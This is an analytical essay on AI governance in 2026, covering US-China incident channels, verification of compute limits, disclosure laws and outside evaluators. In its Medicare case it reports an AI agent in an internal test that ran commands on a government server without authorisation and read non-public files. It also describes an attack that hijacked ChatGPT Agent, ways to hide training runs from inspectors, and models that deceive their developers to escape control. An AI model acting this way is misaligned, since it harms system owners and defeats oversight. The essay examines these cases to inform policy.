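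The governments have not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI, or a market crash.

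Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country would likely trigger contact between the two governments. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold, and probably assign technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI. She said both leaders should hear quickly of any incident that affected the control of nuclear weapons.

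The alert threshold is hard to set because every alert gives a rival information. If it is low, officials will have to reveal weaknesses in their own companies' systems several times a year and may stop reporting, but a high threshold will leave the channel unused during the ambiguous intrusions that are easiest to misread. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

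At the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, Xi called for more communication to guard against AI's safety risks, and Trump told reporters that at least minimal safeguards were a good thing. When asked what these would be, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI, though VOA notes that no written statement included this.

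Unusually, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, who led the first round in September, run the dialogue alongside the two countries' trade negotiations. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives 27 November as the date of the next round. No public account of its results seems to have appeared by early December. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the talks next consider what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had already said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release.

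Military contacts have made steadier progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials from the two countries discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that a maritime working group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. It adds that a memorandum on preventing military accidents is still unfinished, partly because of disagreements inside the US administration. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon official in the title, said in early December that Washington wanted "strategic stability" but still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region.

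Much of this stability depends on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump assured Xi their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them were in charge. Both will eventually leave office, and the US–China trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. The missing details of the incident channel matter more than the warmth of the leaders' meetings, because a channel with permanent staff and agreed procedures could outlast both leaders.

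### What hotlines did in the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly half a day to receive and decode one of the Soviet leader's messages. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the next year. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the link to tell Moscow that they were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the aircraft for an American intervention in the war. This is the closest precedent for a message explaining that an AI agent has broken into a foreign network by accident.

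The link was less useful when the two sides understood each other and disagreed. President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help, and the war went on for nine years. A hotline also does nothing about errors that unfold faster than leaders can talk. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook reflected sunlight for American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to judge the alarm false, which he did without consulting anyone in Washington.

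China's record with crisis hotlines is discouraging. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, US officials spent hours trying to get Chinese officials to answer the phone. In 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officials may have had political reasons to stay silent in both cases, which better communications equipment would not have changed.

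The Soviet Union and the United States went well beyond their original link. In 1971 they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorized incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. In 1987, 24 years after setting up the link, they agreed to create permanent centres for exchanging such notices. The AI channel still lacks both an agreed trigger for notification and the staff to handle it. A delay of a few months in defining an AI incident is short by comparison, although AI systems are changing much faster than missiles did.

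Governments also knew more about their own warheads than they know about their companies' AI agents. An American president could ask his generals whether a bomb was missing. If Beijing asks whether an American agent is inside its power grid, officials in Washington may not know, because the company has not noticed or has not reported it. Triolo therefore puts domestic reporting first.

### If neither side slows down

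So far, warmer relations have not slowed AI development. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that US laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*. Washington tightened chip restrictions the week of the summit. *Handshakes and the ‘Silicon Curtain’*, an editorial in Hong Kong's The Standard, describes two competing groups of countries: the US-led Pax Silica, whose 26 signatories are working to secure AI supply chains, and a Chinese-led AI organization with 37 members. The editorial concludes that the race has entered a sharper phase, but notes that Pax Silica is non-binding and that some countries, such as Kazakhstan, belong to both groups.

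Even if no one develops AI more slowly, warmer relations can lower the risk of war, because a government that doesn't expect an attack is less likely to mistake an accident for one. They can also make it easier to share warnings about misuse, and they give leaders less of an excuse for emergency powers.

Continued development can cancel the gain, however. If there are n serious incidents a year and each has probability q of leading to a military crisis, the expected number of crises a year is n × q. A good channel might halve q, but if more numerous and capable agents cause four times as many incidents, the expected number of crises still doubles.

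The effect on loss of control is weaker still. A developer that must release its model in March has the same time for testing however good relations are between the US and China. Better relations help only if they lead governments to allow more time, or if the two countries exchange testing methods that find more faults in the time available. The exchange that Bessent expects could include such methods. Even if the two states stopped competing, American companies would still compete with one another, as would Chinese companies.

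The current warmth in US–China relations may depend on the American lead in AI. Chan told AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that Trump's confidence in that lead gives him more leeway to approve these talks. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a panel covered by VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If it does, Trump or his successor may become less willing to talk just as both countries' AI systems become capable of causing more serious incidents.

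## The ability to reach and verify international agreements

States that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if each can check what the other is doing. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear missiles in 1972, while they were backing opposite sides in Vietnam. That agreement and its successors let each side use its own satellites and other intelligence tools to check compliance, and forbade the other side from interfering with them, as Scher notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

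Even friendly states may have no way to verify an agreement with each other. If Britain and the United States agreed today to limit the size of AI training runs, each would have to rely on figures reported by the companies themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that neither country, nor the European Union, has an independent technical way to confirm such figures.

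The ability to make agreements that last has five parts:

- Shared technical understanding means that governments agree roughly on what a model can do and how to test it. Better tests reveal faults and dangerous abilities, which helps against accidents, misuse and loss of control even without a treaty.
- A forum gives officials a place to bargain and pass on warnings. It mainly lowers the risk of war, but a timely warning about terrorists or an escaped AI agent also helps against misuse and loss of control.
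- Agreed thresholds settle in advance what counts as a forbidden training run or a reportable incident. Training limits act mostly on loss of control and misuse, and incident thresholds on accidents and war.
- Verification reduces the suspicion that leads states to hurry or to strike first, so it acts on loss of control and war. It also makes it harder for a government to build a system for a power grab in secret.
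- A response to breaches gives states a reason to comply. It helps with whichever pathways the agreement covers, although a harsh response, such as sabotage, can itself start a war.

### Checking a limit on AI training

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the strictest limit among the proposals reviewed in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm both that declared work is what the operator says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known data centre or a hidden one.

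Inspectors verifying an AI agreement first have to find the chips. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. Inspectors at the factories could record every AI chip as it left. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres.

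Millions of chips are already in use, though. Koopmanschap and Barten report that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Even when inspectors know who owns a chip, they may not know which building it is in. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips researchers use as a standard unit, draw about 10 megawatts, and their cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. A thousand need only the kind of chillers that hospitals and hotels have, and a hundred fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Those results assume that nobody is hiding anything, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed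 site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If each chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, even 10,000 would reach the limit in three days.

Once inspectors have located the chips, operators declare what they are using them for, and inspectors try to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a forbidden run. Ten thousand chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, the other 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations, or half the agreement's limit. An operator who hid that much work every month could break the agreement in two months.

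Physical inspection is currently the most practical way to check declarations. Inspectors can count chips and install cameras without any new technology, and Scher and Thiergart argue that this kind of access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. One precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978. Another is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, though no member has ever done so. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could also start soon, but they depend on somebody being willing to talk.

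Counting chips doesn't show what they are computing. Inspectors could rerun samples of the declared work and compare the results, but they would need a computing cluster that both sides trust. Chips could also record their own activity. Many already count operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and an operator may be able to tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. If work started now, they would be in general use between 2032 and 2034. Of the 20 hardware methods Ansari rates, the ones most needed for a treaty are the least mature.

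Power data might be available sooner. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one AI chip and trained a program to recognise the power pattern of the chip's permitted work. The program caught nearly all hidden training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. But it fails if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the permitted work, because it then learns to treat training as permitted. This is a promising laboratory result, but inspectors can't use the method yet because a commercial data centre has thousands of chips and an operator who can adapt to the test.

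States won't accept any of these checks if inspectors can steal their models. Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive data on devices that both sides have vetted, so that inspectors learn whether the operator complied and little else. No such device can yet withstand attack by a determined state. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explores how to avoid this problem by recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

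### How a limit wears out

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose that training a dangerous model today would occupy 10,000 H100s for a month. About 370 would be enough after three years at the slow rate, or about 170 after one year at the fast rate. Either cluster would be too small for satellites to find, so governments could lower the legal limit on training compute but might not be able to enforce it.

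These estimates probably overstate how quickly small groups catch up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that better algorithms have so far mostly benefited developers who train at large scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with about a fifth of the training computation. But both companies have enormous clusters, so this comparison doesn't show what someone with a few hundred chips could do.

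A violator could also spread training over many sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that new training methods that need less communication between chips make large runs harder to detect and shut down. Ansari notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though frontier models are far larger. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the data links between groups of chips, so that each group can still answer users' questions but can't train efficiently with the others.

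An agreement could also restrict research into better algorithms, but verifying that restriction is even harder. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Nobody can find every cluster of that size. Still, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) argues that restricting chips may therefore slow the research too.

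Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, three years of progress would take 30. AI systems that do research themselves could make that time much shorter, since they are easier to copy and hide than scientists.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study why developers skip safety precautions. In its model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.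 The larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less on taking risks.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices.

Suppose nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to a safe rival. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at

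s = µ / (e × n),

and if that is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

If every team knows all the capabilities and the best team leads the next by Δ, the second team can overtake only by being less safe than the leader by more than Δ. When the leader's AI would succeed with probability s, the second team's would then succeed with probability s − Δ at most. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team, where e is the level of enmity. The second team stops competing when these two values are equal, at s = Δ/e. The leader can't be any safer than that without losing the race. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the leader accepts a 90% chance of disaster.

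The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because teams that discover they are close together, or that they are weak, have a reason to gamble. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and having fewer teams usually does too.

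This doesn't mean governments should avoid learning about each other's AI. The safest case requires teams to be ignorant of their own abilities, which no treaty can arrange. The practical choice is between the last two columns, where the difference is smaller and sharing information is sometimes safer. The result also depends on there being a single race with one winner, in which nobody can respond to what a rival does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms share the risk of disaster and each chooses how fast to advance. In that model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace.

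In the model, an enforceable agreement changes the result more than information does. If every team must take full precautions (s = 1), the most capable team still wins and nobody causes a disaster. Inspectors would have to check the teams' precautions as well as their capabilities, because the precautions prevent disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, but it is easy to add enforcement to their model. Suppose the second team considers cheating by just enough to overtake the leader. Inspectors catch it with probability d, in which case the leader wins and the cheat also pays a penalty P. Cheating doesn't pay if

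d × P > (1 − d) × (e − Δ).

With maximum enmity, a lead of 0.1 and a penalty equal to half the value of a successful AI project, inspectors must catch at least 64% of violations to deter cheating. With no penalty, cheating is worthwhile unless detection is certain. Most work on verification doesn't address what should happen after inspectors find a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, leave this unspecified.

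### Alarm systems for disease and nuclear accidents

States could agree to warn each other about AI incidents long before they agreed to limit training. The International Health Regulations already require this for disease. Governments have 48 hours to assess an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization. They must report any event that meets at least two of four criteria: it has serious effects on health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread across borders, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. A government therefore has to report before it is sure what is happening. However, the organization can't punish governments that report late, which weakens the requirement.

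The International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear events runs from 1 to 7. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 rates 5, and the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 rates 7. The scale gives officials in different countries a common vocabulary, but accurate ratings can be slow to arrive. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of 2011 at 4 and took a month to raise it to 7. A separate convention, which states adopted a few months after Chernobyl, creates the duty to warn other countries.

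AI has no equivalent of either system. Mengesha (2026) observes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers set their own internal triggers for action and concentrate on prevention, but plan little for a joint response when prevention fails. AI incidents are also hard to classify. If a model copies itself out of a laboratory but can't improve itself further, officials may disagree about whether this is an emergency. AI developers may not have decades to learn from smaller events, as nuclear and health authorities did.

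Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would record in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. He cites experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid a shared catastrophe, and cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was enough. An imperfect threshold may therefore be better than none. The US–China incident channel still has no agreed trigger. The health rules look like the better model for one, because officials can answer four yes-or-no questions faster than they can agree on how serious an incident is.

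### International bodies and American opposition

Governments have created several international forums on AI, but none has the power to inspect a data centre. In 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched a network of government AI testing institutes, which includes the United States but not China. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly decided to set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These bodies can build shared technical understanding.

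China wants a larger role for international institutions. Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports that Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai, that could set rules for AI. Xi also wants AI to stay "always under human control", according to Journal du Net's *Donald Trump rejette toute réglementation mondialiste de l'IA* (2026). Neither position commits China to allowing foreign inspectors into its data centres.

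Trump said at the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he conceded that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful management (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). He has argued that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. A limit on training would set back the leading country the most, and even more so if others cheated.

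Scher and Thiergart hope for an ambitious agreement but concede that one may be unnecessary in the short term if the United States keeps its lead through export controls and very strong security. The US government could then control frontier development through domestic law. But that argument depends on a lasting lead and a government willing to regulate, and Journal du Net reports that the Trump administration prefers to let the industry regulate itself.

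Trump's objection doesn't rule out every kind of agreement, since he discussed AI with Xi on the same day. The United States has also been working with smaller groups of countries. On 15 November, it signed a declaration with nine partners to protect sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. One signatory, South Korea, is home to two of the three makers of high-speed memory for AI chips. Such a group could help track chips if its members ever wanted to enforce a limit, but its current purpose is to secure their own supply.

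### Who controls the enforcers

A body strong enough to stop dangerous AI projects could also help someone seize power. Its leaders might shut down a rival's data centres and spare those of their allies, or its inspectors might pass secrets to one government. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to listen to Iraqi military communications.

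Baker and colleagues recommend limiting checks to the largest clusters and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Remote off-switches for AI chips need shared approval most, because whoever controlled them could cripple another country's economy. Suppose five governments hold keys, and each has a 10% chance of wanting to abuse the switch and, separately, an 80% chance of approving a justified shutdown.

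| Approval needed | Chance of abuse | Chance that a justified shutdown goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One designated government | 10% | 80% |
| Any three of the five | 0.9% | 94% |
| All five | 0.001% | 33% |

Requiring three keys works well here because the governments decide independently. If three of them belonged to an alliance and always followed its leader, the chance of abuse would return to 10%. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such a system of shared control in detail.

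Another protection is to separate inspection from punishment, so that a captured agency could do less harm. The IAEA, for example, can report a violation but must leave sanctions to its member states or the UN Security Council. The United States and China can both veto the council's decisions, though, so under the same arrangement for AI, the council could not punish the two countries that a training limit would most need to restrain.

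## What governments know about frontier AI development

A government has to know what its AI companies are doing before it can warn a rival about an AI incident or show that those companies are complying with a limit on training. In late 2026, governments learn this through new laws, voluntary tests and the companies' own announcements.

This knowledge is relevant to all five pathways, but it prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose, hypothetically, that government tests catch 80% of dangerous models, officials act in time on half of the warnings, and their action works 75% of the time. They would stop 30% of the dangerous models (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75). Perfect tests would raise that to 37.5%, while acting in time on 80% of the warnings would raise it to 48%.

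### What a government would need to see

| Information | Pathways it helps to stop | Action that must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs, planned and under way | Loss of control, misuse | Arrange tests before anyone uses the model; halt the run if the developer has no adequate safety plan |
| Results of capability and safety tests | Misuse, accident, loss of control | Delay or restrict the release; warn likely targets |
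| Models used only inside the company | Loss of control, power grab | Require monitoring and limit what the models may do |
| Security breaches | Misuse, war | Close the hole, trace stolen copies and warn other developers |
| Incidents | Accident, loss of control, war | Stop the system, tell the victim and, if it is abroad, tell its government |
| Who can command the systems | Power grab | Require several people's approval for dangerous uses; let courts and legislators inspect the records |

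Notice of a training run gives governments their earliest information about a model, before it is finished and can be tested. Test results then show what the model can do, with and without its safeguards. If a model can guide a novice through making a virus, officials can ask the developer not to release it and can warn the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

A company's internal models are easy to overlook because customers never see them. They can be riskier than public models, since staff may run them with fewer safeguards and they may help to build the next generation of AI. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assesses what Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in February 2026 about AI doing the company's research. Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal tests,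 monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how staff used the models. A government that read only the published summary would have had to trust the company's account of that evidence.

A government knows who commands an AI system if it knows who can give the model orders that it will follow, change its training or switch off its monitoring. This knowledge matters most for a power grab, which may involve no dangerous malfunction or intruder. Current laws deal with who commands a system much less than with dangerous capabilities.

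### The channels in late 2026

| Channel | What companies disclose | To whom | When | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, risk assessments, serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Within two weeks for a model that passes the threshold; "without undue delay" for incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
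| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, reports on new models, critical incidents, risks from internal use | The public; the state emergency office for incidents and internal use | At release for new models; 15 days for incidents, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; normally every three months for internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety plans and incidents | The public and the state | 72 hours for incidents | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
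| US and UK testing institutes | Models for testing, sometimes without safeguards | The institutes | Often before release | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Models with strong cyber capabilities | Federal security agencies | Up to 30 days before selected partners get them | None; voluntary |
| Anthropic's outside evaluators | Internal systems, incidents and practices | The evaluators, who can publish findings | Continuing access for METR | None |
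| OpenAI's outside assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | The assessors, who can publish some findings | Short pilot projects | None |
| White House accord | Results of internal checks and outside audits | The company's own board | No deadline | None |

The European Union has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sets specific deadlines: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it is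 uncertain how far it applies to a model used only inside the company that developed it.

California's law is unusual in covering internal use, but it defines critical incidents narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a realised catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

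States can also act after incidents occur. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited 80 incidents as evidence of "loss of control" and of a culture that puts growth before safety.

Congress seems to have passed no comparable federal law by the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes only bills, outlines and promises of investigations. The main candidate is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review.

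The draft that preceded it was stricter than any American law now in force. Auditors with full access to records and staff would have checked each large developer every six months, and fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Its deadlines for reporting incidents matched California's, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

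Other proposals focus on the power to act. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require certain developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Either bill would make a bad test result more likely to lead to a decision to stop.

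### Government testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI models with safeguards removed, so that testers can see what a thief or a skilled attacker could make the models do.

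Such tests have found real faults. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's experts first thought nobody could exploit the holes, but they then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The UK AI Security Institute, which also relies on voluntary agreements, has tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

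The United States has a second, more secretive channel. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, security agencies use a classified benchmark to measure a model's cyber capabilities. If a model passes the threshold, the government asks for up to 30 days with it before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, get early access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this arrangement because nobody outside it can catch mistakes, and notes that the order gives no public criteria for choosing partners.

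The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing AI models on 3 August without disclosing the document, its measures or its starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. There are good reasons to hide a test that reveals how to attack a power grid, but legislators can't judge whether the framework works if they don't know when it applies.

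### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Such evaluators could see how a model behaves during training and daily use, as well as in tests the company has prepared.

Anthropic has gone further in keeping its promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's newer evaluators have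 less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviews only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Apollo Research will ask whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will review the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training.

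OpenAI's terms for its outside evaluators are more restrictive than Anthropic's terms for METR. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that OpenAI can choose which staff Apollo speaks to. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He also reports that Transluce can't publish its results on internal-only models, and that Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Test results on internal-only models and information from staff are what a government would find hardest to get any other way.

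In the White House accord of 29 September, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia committed their companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and give the results to a board committee. The heads of Microsoft and the chip maker AMD attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*). The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), and it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Directors may well learn more from these audits, but the government learns only what a company chooses to share.

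### The Medicare case

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, then read non-public files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

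The prime minister's office learned of the incident 93 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI took 55 days, until 12 August, to record the incident internally, and another 29 to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The news then took nine days to pass through the Australian government to the prime minister's office.

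A monitoring duty could have shortened the 55 days. It might require developers to record everything that agents with internet access do and to investigate suspicious activity within a week. That would have exposed the intrusion by about 25 June, before OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could not have helped, because OpenAI found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of old runs. Without a monitoring duty, such a deadline also gives companies some reason not to look for incidents.

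OpenAI attributed the next 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. California's 15-day reporting deadline would have brought the email forward to 27 August, and New York's 72-hour deadline to 15 August. Neither law as it stands would have solved the problem, because New York's was not in force, the incident probably fell outside California's definition, and California's emergency office has no duty to notify the Australian government. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system should have a duty to tell the owner and the owner's national cybersecurity agency directly within 72 hours, even if it is still investigating.

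Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. Some delay in publishing makes sense, since an early announcement could reveal an unfixed vulnerability to other attackers. That reason doesn't apply to warning the victim privately, which lets them fix the vulnerability.

The government was mostly responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had written to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and staff saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, rated its impact "low" and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency. The country's AI Safety Institute heard nothing until 19 September, after someone in the minister's office asked whether it knew. A staffed contact point would have saved the first day and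 a half. A duty to pass on any report of an unauthorised AI agent within 24 hours would have saved most of the rest, because officials could have alerted the AI specialists while still checking the server.

The prime minister's office could have known in 11 days, allowing a week for monitoring, 72 hours for notice and 24 hours for passing it on, but somebody would still have had to act. Mengesha proposes a registry of emergency plans and suggests that, as an incentive to act, participants could post bonds that they would lose if they did nothing when their own declared trigger was met.

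### Why officials may still not know

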